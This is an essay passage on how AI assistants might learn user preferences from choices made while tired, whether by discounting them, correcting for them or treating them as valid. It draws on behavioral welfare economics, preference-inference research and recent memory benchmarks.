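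Cooling-off periods let buyers cancel a purchase without anyone having to determine whether they were tired or impaired when they made it. Buyers in the European Union generally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase without giving a reason, although food that spoils quickly is exempt, so Ana couldn't use the rule to cancel a pizza order. A US federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made at their homes.

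These rules lend some support to the idea that a choice can bind a person less because of how they made it. But they apply to particular transactions and don't rank anyone's wants. They also let the buyer decide later whether to keep the purchase. Ana can't make that decision if an assistant quietly gives her tired orders a quarter of their weight.

### Who decides which states are impaired

A delivery company that earns much of its money after ten at night has a reason to classify few states as impaired, while a health insurer that offers a diet app has a reason to classify many that way. Measuring declines in attention or memory doesn't remove this problem, because the declines come in degrees and someone has to pick a cutoff. Bernheim and Rangel propose stating every exclusion openly and showing what changes without it. The top of Ben's list is the same with or without the tired orders,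 so there is little to dispute. The top of Ana's list changes, so anyone who wants to exclude her tired orders has to justify it.

The tired state also may not be the faulty one. Bernheim points out that people may find happiness by living in the moment and overintellectualize when they plan ahead. He wonders whether economists who favor people's plans over their choices in the moment are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

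Choices made while rested can mislead too. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines someone who splits a prize equally to avoid guilt but would be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split. No choice could reveal this, because they would feel responsible for any split they chose. Ana may order salad on her rested days partly to avoid guilt, and she might enjoy a pizza more if the assistant picked it than if she had to order it herself. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, try to handle such cases by combining choices with people's reports of their well-being.

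*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) raises a more basic objection to much of behavioral economics. It argues that there is no rational self with settled preferences beneath people's errors. This objection applies less to Bernheim's test than to most, since he also doubts that such preferences exist and looks only for misunderstandings. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) replies to Sugden's criticisms at more length.

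### People who are nearly always tired

Suppose Ana has a baby and places 95 of her next 100 orders while tired. If the assistant discards those, it has only five orders to learn from, and there is about a one in eight chance that most of them are for pizza even though she prefers salad when rested. Giving the tired orders a weight of 0.25 keeps more of the data, but it only moves the estimate from −1.74 to −1.23, which still puts pizza well ahead. If she placed all 100 orders while tired, the weight would cancel out and the estimate would be −2 with or without it.

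Filtering out choices made while tired leaves the assistant knowing almost nothing about new parents, night-shift workers and others who seldom get enough sleep, while giving those choices less weight barely changes what it learns about them. If the system serves many users, filtering also means that what it learns about people in general will come mainly from those with regular hours and undisturbed sleep.

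Bernheim and Rangel consider people whose choices are nearly all suspect, but their examples are young children and people with dementia or severe brain injuries. For these people, a planner could substitute the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound. This approach doesn't suit a nurse on permanent nights well. Her hospital trusts her to give the right drugs at four in the morning, so it would be odd for an assistant not to trust her choice of dinner. Suitable substitutes would also be hard to find. Bernheim and Rangel warn against using the choices of someone without abnormal experiences, such as panic attacks, in place of those of someone who has them. A rested stranger with similar tastes may want something different just because they don't know what it is like to eat after a night shift.

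Defenders of discounting can reply by following Bernheim and discounting only orders that rest on a misunderstanding, so the orders of a nurse who knows the menu count in full. They can also measure impairment against each person's usual condition, which makes four in the morning an ordinary hour for the nurse. But that standard would not protect a parent who has been misreading menus for six months, because misreading them has become usual.

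Defenders of discounting can also restrict the discount to decisions whose results the person will experience in a different state. The orders Ana places when tired would count fully toward tonight's dinner and less toward a vacation she takes while her parents look after the baby. This seems the most reasonable reply, and it follows from Bernheim and Rangel's own treatment of hunger. It also gives up the idea that tired orders deserve less weight in general, since their weight would depend on what the assistant is predicting.

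## The case for modeling the state and correcting for it

The correction view treats tired behavior like a reading from a bathroom scale known to be two kilos too heavy, which is still useful once the two kilos are subtracted. The assistant keeps every order and adjusts for the effect of tiredness. This view's main advantage over discounting is that new parents and night-shift workers, who are often tired, stay in the data. The difficulty is estimating how much tiredness changes what people order.

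### Inferring wants and errors together

The usual method is Bayesian inference, which starts from how plausible each explanation is and then updates according to how well it predicts the record. For an order history, an explanation has several parts:

P(wants, beliefs, biases, states | orders) ∝ P(orders | wants, beliefs, biases, states) × P(wants) × P(beliefs) × P(biases) × P(states)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that a person with these wants, beliefs and biases, in these states, would place these orders. The other factors are priors, the probabilities of each part before the assistant saw any orders. A prior on states might give tiredness a higher probability at eleven at night than at noon. A late pizza order then raises the probability that Ana likes pizza, that she thought the salad place had closed, and that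 she was tired. If she also orders pizza at noon, tiredness becomes a weaker explanation for her orders.

Suppose the assistant knows which orders Ben placed while tired, and that tiredness lowers his consistency, β, from 1 to 0.25. He orders salad 56% of the time when tired, which corresponds to a β·Δu of 0.25. Dividing by β gives a Δu of +1, the same as his rested orders give, whereas pooling gave +0.68. But the gain over dropping his tired orders is small. Each one carries about 8% as much Fisher information about Δu as a rested order does, so all 40 are worth about three rested ones.

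Ana's tired orders are worth much more. Tiredness pushes her by 3 toward pizza, which turns her +1 for salad into −2. If the assistant knows the size of this push, it can add the 3 back, making her 40 tired orders worth about 21 rested ones. The table shows what happens when it assumes the wrong size.

| Assumed push toward pizza | Ana's estimated rested Δu, 40% of orders tired | Ana's estimated rested Δu, all orders tired |
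|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −2 |
| 1 | +0.34 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.70 | 0 |
| 3 (correct) | +1.00 | +1 |
| 4 | +1.22 | +2 |

With her usual mix of rested and tired orders, the rested orders limit the error in the estimate, and salad still ranks first even if the assumed push is off by 2. If she orders only when tired, the estimate is off by the full error in the assumed push.

The assistant can't get around this by learning the size of the push from Ana's own orders. If it treats the size as unknown, it uses up her tired orders in estimating the push, so its estimate of what she wants when rested depends only on her rested orders. The correction improves that estimate only if the assistant has a prior on the push from another source, such as other users or experiments. For a new parent with almost no rested orders, the corrected estimate will mostly reflect how tiredness affects other people.

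### A simulated walk past the donut store

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) gave an early demonstration of joint inference in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to eat at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. The walkers follow a version of the choice rule described earlier, so they are more likely to take better routes, but they can be wrong about which places are open and can give in to temptation.

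Temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives. A "naive" walker doesn't foresee such reversals, while a "sophisticated" one does.

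In one scene, a walker takes the shortest path toward the cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and goes in. This is odd for someone who simply prefers donuts, because the store's other branch was closer to the start. In another scene, a walker takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store. The program started with many combinations of wants, beliefs, discounting and consistency, all equally probable, and calculated how well each explained the walk. Assuming accurate beliefs and identical donut stores, it inferred that the first walker was either very erratic or naive. A naive walker had to prefer the cafe to the donuts, but weakly enough for the donuts to be tempting.

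Without those assumptions, more explanations are possible. The first walker may not have known that the nearer donut store was open, or may prefer the second branch. If the noodle shop was closed, the second walker may have headed there thinking it was open, then settled for the cafe. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of the two walks in their own words, and their top three types of explanation were the same as the program's. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, partly because temptation explains a walk only if the walker's preferences fall within a narrow range.

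The last test used three walks by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the cafe as the person's preference.

That is 27 people out of 50, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. The judges also couldn't know what a simulated walker wanted, and they may share an opinion about donuts and vegetables. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses. The study does show that counting meals and modeling how someone came to eat them can lead to opposite conclusions.

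Nobody in the study was tired, and the simulated people had fixed habits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this work, like several later attempts to model human error, assumes that a person's way of acting stays the same over time. A model of fatigue would have to let the person's discounting or consistency change with the time of day.

### The inversion problem

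The case for correction also applies to systems that already predict behavior well. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos and has coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the bags empty quickly, the pantry orders larger ones, then more of them. It predicts the owner's behavior very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

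They call this an inversion problem, in which the designer wants to know a mental state that the data don't record and has to infer it from behavior. They compare it to sonar, which measures only how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance takes physics, and depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. More echoes would not help someone who didn't know the physics, and more data about snacks would likewise only improve the pantry's predictions of snacking.

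Kleinberg and colleagues also give an example that involves fatigue. Developers often use radiologists' diagnoses to train programs that read X-rays, and research the paper cites suggests that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts what radiologists say will reproduce those errors. As of 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no such program that accounted for fatigue, and developers typically didn't even record how long the radiologist had been working.

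The radiologist is an easier case than Ana. The patient either has a tumor or doesn't, and nobody thinks a radiologist's standards for spotting one should loosen at six in the evening. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of fatigue against later test results and subtract it. There is no such test for Ana's choice of dinner. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences.

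### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) formally models a user scrolling through a feed. The user has an impulsive system, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective system, which looks ahead. The model counts the reflective system's benefit as the user's benefit. If an item engages the impulsive system, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay on the feed.

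The model has four quantities. While the reflective system is still interested, an item is worth v to it on average, and the time would be worth W if spent on something else. After each item, the reflective system wants to continue with probability q. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive system is p, which they call "moreishness". For a user who opens the app, the averages are:

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

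net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the part after that, when the impulsive system keeps the user scrolling and each further item costs them W. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away altogether. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| Moreishness, p | Items seen | Net benefit |
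|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees only session lengths will take the rise from two items to six as a success, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that the level of moreishness (p) that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero, provided that the platform can change only moreishness, the content is worth more than the alternative (v > W), and the user correctly anticipates the average benefit of a visit.

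The conditions matter because more engaging content is often also better. If v or q rises and p stays the same, longer sessions do mean happier users. Session length can also be misleading when nobody is impulsive, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

Asking users helps tell these cases apart. If users say they wanted to see two items on average but they saw five, the three extra items imply a p of 0.75. However, the platform shouldn't simply minimize regretted time, because that time would be zero for someone who never opens the app.

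The model has no variable for tiredness, but we can add one. Suppose p is 0.5 when a user is rested and 0.75 when they are tired. One session of each kind then produces eight items of data. The tired session produces five of them but only a quarter of the total benefit. Engagement records would therefore overrepresent the tired state even if the user were tired only half the time.

Impulsive behavior is different from impaired behavior, though. A well-rested person at a party can empty a bowl of chips without noticing, and a nurse at the end of a night shift can compare two pension plans carefully. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations. Tiredness may also affect deliberation itself. Someone who reads a contract twice at midnight and still misunderstands it has not acted on impulse, so a correction that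 only removes impulses would leave the error in place. Two-system models can't be used to detect this kind of error, because they take the reflective system as their standard.

### Steering an algorithm, and seeing past it

Users can try to correct an algorithm by ignoring recommendations they don't want to encourage. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculated how far ahead users have to look for this to benefit them. In one of his examples, someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The user's reflective system determines whether to play a recommendation, and the impulsive system determines how long the user listens. The algorithm favors the singer because those sessions run longer.

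Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 8. Accepting the singer brings 8 every time. Refusing brings nothing now and, if the algorithm responds at once, 10 every time afterward. Let γ be the value of a reward one recommendation from now, relative to the same reward immediately. Accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so refusing pays only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must exceed

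r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

If the singer were worth 9.5, the required horizon would be 20. Users with shorter horizons go along with the algorithm's recommendations. The threshold applies when other users' behavior pushes the algorithm strongly toward the tempting option, and it assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm has access to their strategies.

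A button to show disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does and pressing the button carries a penalty of 1, the required horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. Shirali derived this result mathematically and did not test it on users. It also assumes a fully rational reflective system. If tiredness makes people look less far ahead, they will steer least when their behavior most needs correcting.

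In principle, a system can correct for the user's state without any effort from the user if the available options vary from choice to choice. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) assume that a reflective system controls a fixed share of choices and always picks the favorite option. An impulsive system controls the rest and picks each option in proportion to how strongly it attracts the person, which may depend on how familiar or eye-catching it is.

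Suppose salad is someone's favorite but has a pull of 1, while pizza, burgers and noodles each have a pull of 3, and the reflective system makes 20% of the choices. On a menu with one other dish, salad gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4, or 40% of orders. On a menu with two others, it also comes last, with 31%. Anyone counting orders from these menus would conclude that this person likes salad least. But when all four dishes are on the menu, salad comes first, with 28% of orders to 24% for each of the others.

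Adding a dish to the menu helps distinguish the two systems. If the new dish is inferior, it draws orders away only from the impulsive system, so the favorite's odds against the other existing dishes rise. Salad's odds against pizza, for example, rise from 0.67 to 0.92 when burgers are added. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to uniquely determine the ranking, the pulls and the reflective share. They also report that their model fit an existing set of human choices between rewards at different times better than several standard models did.

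An assistant that has only shown Ana menus of two dishes could not use this method. It would also need her choices from menus of three, and the share of choices she makes reflectively would have to be the same across menus. If she deliberates less when tired, the assistant would need her choices from both menu sizes when she is tired and when she is rested.

### When the model of error is wrong

All these corrections depend on a description of how people go wrong, which will never be exact. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied the consequences by simulating people whose wants they knew. They gave the simulated people various biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, and had a program infer their wants from their actions.

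When the program had a correct model of people's bias, it could often infer more about the preferences of biased people than of perfectly rational ones. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while other short-sighted drivers merged normally. Observing the most short-sighted drivers removed about half of the program's uncertainty about their preferences.

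The results were far worse when the program instead treated a biased person as merely inconsistent, the standard assumption in preference learning. In some cases the program would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial guess. But an approximate model of the bias was often good enough. A program that modeled people as short-sighted, but with the wrong formula, still did better than one that assumed random error. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that gaining the full benefit of a bias requires modeling it precisely.

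Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred preferences. But the proof requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the program happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

Their more hopeful result assumes that behavior responds smoothly to wants. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as someone comes to want chocolate more, it must not become more likely again as that want keeps growing. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred wants is at most a constant times the average error in the model of behavior, so a better model lowers this limit. The assumption fails even in some simple navigation problems.

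Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The program's estimate of where a player was trying to land steadily improved as the researchers shifted its assumptions from near-perfect play toward a model trained to imitate these players. The errors were real human errors, but they came from misunderstanding a game, and the intended landing place was already known.

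These findings can be reconciled. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what a person wants, but those conclusions can be only slightly wrong. In Ana's table, with her usual mix of orders, assuming a push of 2 or 4 when the true push is 3 does limited damage, while assuming no push reverses the order of her list.

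Models of fatigue in chatbot research are still crude. The noise tests in *Beyond Binary Preferences* represent a tired annotator as someone who occasionally picks a label at random. Even their "systematic" errors move a rating up or down with equal probability, so they have no overall direction. A model like this could describe Ben but not Ana. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that research on annotator bias has focused on relatively stable differences between people rather than on changes within one person.

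Another recent proposal, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), adjusts the consistency assumed for each response. It objects that earlier methods set one level for a whole scenario, so when a scenario is likely to trigger a bias, they also discount the responses of people who avoided it. The same objection applies to giving every late-night order a low β.

### What the learned wants describe

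Carroll and colleagues warn that existing methods learn how a person would currently evaluate things, rather than the person's preferences. Those evaluations depend on visceral factors, moods, beliefs and biases as well as on lasting wants. A program that watches a weak chess player, for example, may infer that the player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a learned reward function describes a person's current cognitive state, meaning everything internal that affects the person's evaluations. On this account, what an assistant learns from Ana at nine in the evening describes how she evaluates things at that time, which may differ from how she evaluates them at other times.

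Supporters of correction can reply that this is the reason to include biases and states in the likelihood. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can model them completely. They consider the standard choice rule clearly wrong as a description of people and see little prospect of writing every human bias as a formula. They also cite proofs that, in general, behavior alone can't separate what people want from the errors they make. And they are skeptical that a person has one true set of preferences to recover.

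They do think that hunger and similar factors should generally not count as changes in what a person wants. Someone who turns down a second breakfast still likes breakfast. But they add that anyone who models such factors separately is taking a position on what ought to count. In Ana's case, the designer must decide whether the push of 3 toward pizza is a bias or a want. Both versions predict the same orders, but an assistant that treats the push as a bias corrects for it and recommends salad on a tired evening, while one that treats it as a want recommends pizza.

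## The case for treating tired and rested wants as equally valid

If the push toward pizza is a want, there is nothing to correct. Ana wants salad when she is rested and pizza when she is tired. Both wants are hers, and the assistant should act on whichever one she has at the time. Someone who holds this view can admit that tired people make slips, but rejects the idea that rested wants are the real ones and tired wants are distorted versions of them.

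### The agent inside the shell

The main argument for this view comes from a dispute in economics. Infante and colleagues criticize preference purification, which means working out what people would choose if they reasoned without error and treating that as what they really want. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", imagine a chooser with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Bernheim and Rangel's method of removing suspect choices is a milder version of the same idea. Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on a model of a person as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. In this model, the agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it bad information and carries out its decisions badly.

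They object that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Economists who rely on it offer psychological explanations for errors but none for correct choices, which need explaining just as much. Dividing the mind into an impulsive system and a reflective one doesn't solve this problem. The impulsive system evolved earlier, and the reflective one seems to assist it when it has difficulty, so there is no obvious reason for the reflective system to have a complete set of preferences of its own. This also counts against models that equate a user's benefit with the benefit to their reflective system.

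In one thought experiment, Joe goes to a cafeteria and chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but exceptional intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. That may still not tell him which is better, because he would need some way to trade health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a single correct way exists. If his reasoning leaves the matter open, he can follow his inclination toward whatever is in front without making a mistake. Removing Joe's mistakes therefore doesn't uncover a settled preference for fruit.

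Ana has a better reason to switch than Joe, because tiredness changes what a meal does for a person, while a dish's place on the counter has nothing to do with how good it is to eat. But tiredness, unlike the dish's place, may also weaken attention and self-control. SuperReasoner has unlimited amounts of both, so the argument doesn't apply to orders that Ana places because she missed something on the menu.

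The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work was among the critique's targets, replied in *On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016). "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Hausman questions three claims he finds in the critique: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *‘On the Econ within’* that his defense still relies on an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) found no explicit consensus on what purified preferences are supposed to be.

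### Choices that fail by the chooser's own standards

One reply relies only on standards the person actually holds, without assuming an inner agent. On Hausman's definition, someone prefers x to y if they rank x higher after considering everything they think bears on the value of each. So a tired person who overlooks something they consider important has fallen short of their own standard.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices can reasonably be called mistakes. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and buyers faced with complicated tariffs often miss the cheapest, even though they would rather pay less for the same thing. The researchers also allow that a model with two conflicting systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. But they see no comparable standard for deciding whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the better choice.

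Suppose a user who normally likes long, carefully qualified answers asks for three sentences at the end of a hard day. She will read the answer now, with hardly any attention left, so a short answer is worth more to her than a long one she can't take in. Her tired want should decide the length, even though purification would favor the long answer because she would want it if she had unlimited attention. She would presumably still expect the short answer to warn her about a dangerous drug interaction.

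Suppose that after two bad nights and a quarrel with her manager, the same user tells the assistant to send an angry resignation letter. She may have forgotten that her visa depends on the job, which would be a mistake like the one about tariffs. If she has forgotten nothing, her tired judgment that the job is intolerable could be as sound as her rested judgment that it is bearable. People also talk themselves into staying in bad jobs, so the assistant can't assume that the rested view is the true one. Even so, it shouldn't necessarily send the letter, because she will live with the result for months. She will be rested for much of that time, and the wants she has then are hers too.

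### Learning what people want in each state

This view replaces u(option), a single number for how much a person wants an option, with u(option, state). For Ana, the assistant would keep both values of Δu for salad, +1 when rested and −2 when tired.

The assistant then has to distinguish the state in which a person chooses from the state in which they experience the result. The natural rule is to go by the second:

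choose the option x with the highest u(x, state of the result)

If that state is uncertain, the assistant can average u(x, s) over the possible states s, weighted by their probabilities. Ana's average Δu for salad is 1 − 3p, where p is the probability that she will be tired, so the assistant would pick pizza when p is above one third.

When Ana orders dinner for immediate delivery, she is in the same state when she orders as when she eats. But when she asks for a weekly plan on Sunday morning, she is rested, and she may be tired when she eats some of the meals. If she will be tired on five evenings and rested on two, the rule gives her five pizzas and two salads. She may dislike this plan when she reads it, since she wants salad at the time. Because the rule treats tired and rested wants as equally valid, it can override either.

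A field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues discuss, separates people's hunger when they choose from their hunger when the food arrives. Workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and delivery was set for one of those same two times. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy. The rule would ignore their hunger when choosing and go by their expected hunger at delivery. Infante and colleagues agree that the time of choosing gives no good reason to want a different snack a week later, but they don't think this settles which snack is more rational.

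Estimating tired and rested preferences separately takes more data. The standard errors would be about 0.29 for Ana's 60 rested orders and 0.49 for her 40 tired ones, compared with 0.20 for a single estimate from all 100. If the assistant also distinguished hungry from not hungry, stressed from calm, and drunk from sober, the 100 orders would be split among 16 combinations, about six for each.

The method also treats errors as wants. Ben chooses carelessly when tired, so an assistant that keeps β fixed at 1 would estimate his tired want at only +0.25. It would then order the wrong dish again if pizza came with a discount worth 0.8 to him.

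### When a result outlasts the state

The rule gives no clear answer when a person experiences the result in more than one state. Suppose Ana has to commit to one dish for a month and will be rested for three quarters of the dinners. The weighted sum of her wants is

0.75 × (+1) + 0.25 × (−2) = +0.25

so salad wins narrowly. But this sum assumes that her wants in both states are on the same scale, and her orders can't show that, because choices reveal only the product β·Δu. If her consistency when tired is 0.5 instead of 1, the same tired orders imply a Δu of −4. The sum is then −0.25, and pizza wins. More orders of the same kind would not help. The threshold of one third depends on the same assumption. Economists face a similar problem when they try to compare how much two people want something.

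Resigning also changes which states the user will be in later. If her job is exhausting her, quitting will leave her rested more often, so the assistant can't weight her states by how common they have been.

Taken literally, the rule would also justify helping a drunk person drive home, since they would be drunk for the whole drive. Defenders can reply that the possible results include injuries to other people and years of sober regret. That is a good reply, but it limits the rule to choices whose effects fall mostly on the user and end when the impairment does, which covers most choices about dinner but not resigning from a job.

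For the remaining cases, Infante and colleagues offer a modest alternative they call regularization. A professional deciding for a client may turn the client's inconsistent choices into one consistent model, provided the professional treats the model as a simplification and doesn't claim to have found the client's true preferences. Similarly, an assistant planning Ana's month could assign weights to her two states, but the designer would be choosing those weights rather than discovering something about her.

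### What assistant memories record

An assistant that follows this view has to store each want with the state the user was in at the time. Several memory designs from 2026 leave out passing states. *MemBubble* (2026) prompts a model to extract lasting information about a user from a conversation and not to record momentary emotions, transient states or one-off requests. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) has no category for emotions. It files a message about a frustrating deadline under obligations and makes that category more prominent for a short time.

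ChatGPT's memories also record more lasting mental states than passing ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) classified the mental states in these memories and found that only 20% were emotions and perceptions, while desires and intentions were far more common.

Leaving passing states out of a profile protects it from one bad evening, but it can also lose the condition under which a want applies. Suppose a user writes, "I'm exhausted, so just give me the short version." A memory that discards the exhaustion must either discard the request too or store a liking for short answers without recording when it applies. The user's preference for short answers when tired is a lasting fact about a passing state, so it fits badly into a scheme that keeps lasting things and drops passing ones. *PGMem* (2026) comes closer, because it stores current conditions as "State", general tendencies as "Trait"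 and past events as "Episode". But a trait tends to persist across situations, and Ana's liking for pizza doesn't, so it still doesn't fit.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, criticize existing memory systems for "preference flattening", which means treating a one-off remark and a long-held habit as equally valid. Their remedy gives each stored item three scores:

support = 1 − e^(−n/τ₁)

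duration = 1 − e^(−d/τ₂)

recency = e^(−r/τ₃)

Here n is the number of times the item has come up, d is the time from its first mention to its last, r is the time since the last mention, and the τ's are constants that set how fast each score changes. The model uses a weighted sum of the three scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each user, as its measure of how stable the item is.

They tested this on the archives of seven real people, who supplied 2,508 photos and videos from more than six years, along with notes on their feelings and preferences. A language model turned the records into dialogues. The stability score raised three models' results by 0.3 to 2.7 points out of 100 on questions about the participants' habits and how those habits changed. But it lowered all three models' results on personalized recommendations by about 2.4 points. Zhou and colleagues think the score strengthened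 recurring preferences and weakened details specific to an occasion. With seven participants, differences this small are weak evidence, but the explanation fits the case for recording the user's state. If Ana had ordered pizza on tired evenings every week for a year, the pizza would get a high stability score, which would not show that she wants it only when tired.

### Using a memory in the right state

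A system can also leave more of the interpretation until the user asks for something. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a "user state" for each query, meaning the facts, preferences and decision principles from the user's history that apply to the current task, not a condition such as tiredness. One AI agent lists what the system needs to know about the user for the task, a second plans the search of stored memories, and a third works out which results are still valid and relevant.

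On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test with synthetic user histories, the system answered 61.0% of questions correctly, compared with 53.0% for the best of three other systems using the same language model. Without the inference for each query, its score fell to 54.5%, so most of the advantage seems to come from that step. A system of this kind could also try to find out how tired the user is before it answers.

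Current models often fail to set a preference aside even when they have the relevant information. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations, built with the help of a language model. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. The situations can differ in factors such as the user's physical and emotional state, company, time and money. When eight models chose from four ready-made replies, they handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%.

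In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit left for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply from the list, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. A stricter instruction raised the success rate of GPT-6 Astra's written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%. These figures combine all types of situation, so they don't show how well the models handle tiredness. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models wrote to third parties on a user's behalf. The models that followed stored preferences most closely also applied them most often where they didn't belong.

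Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much people vary from one context to another. They treat a person's psychological profile in a given context as the sum of a stable trait, a state and measurement error. They had a language model estimate 26 characteristics from each of 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, and found that 72% to 74% of the variation was within people rather than between them. They attribute this share to states, but it also includes the error. Scores for the same characteristic from their two rating methods correlated at only 0.06 on average, although the overall shape of each profile matched better. The contexts were different forums, such as those on personal finance and depression, so the result is little evidence about fatigue.

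They then tested AI systems with simulated users. Three chat models changed their answers when the prompt included a description of the user, but the answers differed little between an anxious user and an assertive one. Reward models reacted to the descriptions in conflicting ways. For a distressed user, one scored the same answers 0.76 standard deviations higher than it did with no description, and another scored them 1.12 lower. If developers trained a chatbot with one of these reward models, its treatment of distressed users could depend on which one they picked.

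### Emotional episodes and recovery

A memory that adapts to passing states also has to keep them from overwriting everything else. In *MemEmo*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a good update to add new emotional information without corrupting the user's profile or preferences. They tested five memory systems on long dialogues between an assistant and simulated users, and overall scores on the shorter version ranged from 28% to 43%. GPT-4o-mini scored 68% when it read the whole dialogue without a memory system, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in what the memory systems store and retrieve.

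The benchmark's stability score, however, measures how many unchanged emotional facts survive when the system processes unemotional material, and the five systems kept 66% to 97% of them. Whether one angry evening would damage a stored food preference remains untested. In a more relevant task, a user's feelings contradict the record, and the system can overwrite the old memory, tag it, or let both stand. The five systems made the right choice in only 3% to 14% of cases. Ana's assistant would have to choose the last option for salad and pizza.

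Work on mental health support shows what is needed to track a person's changing state. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used chat histories donated by 22 people to create simulated users, and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. In two thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The researchers tracked recovery through four stages, from acute distress to rebuilding a routine. A user moved up a stage only after two separate messages showed progress, but a new crisis returned them to the first stage immediately.

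After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice pushed long-term plans before the user was ready, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches of the same conversations. The figure was 18.4% when the user came back to the crisis but recovery had stalled, and 10.1% when recovery was going well. Among users who were ready for further steps, 19.2% of the assistant's advice after a crisis was too slow, compared with 14.4% in the calm stretches.

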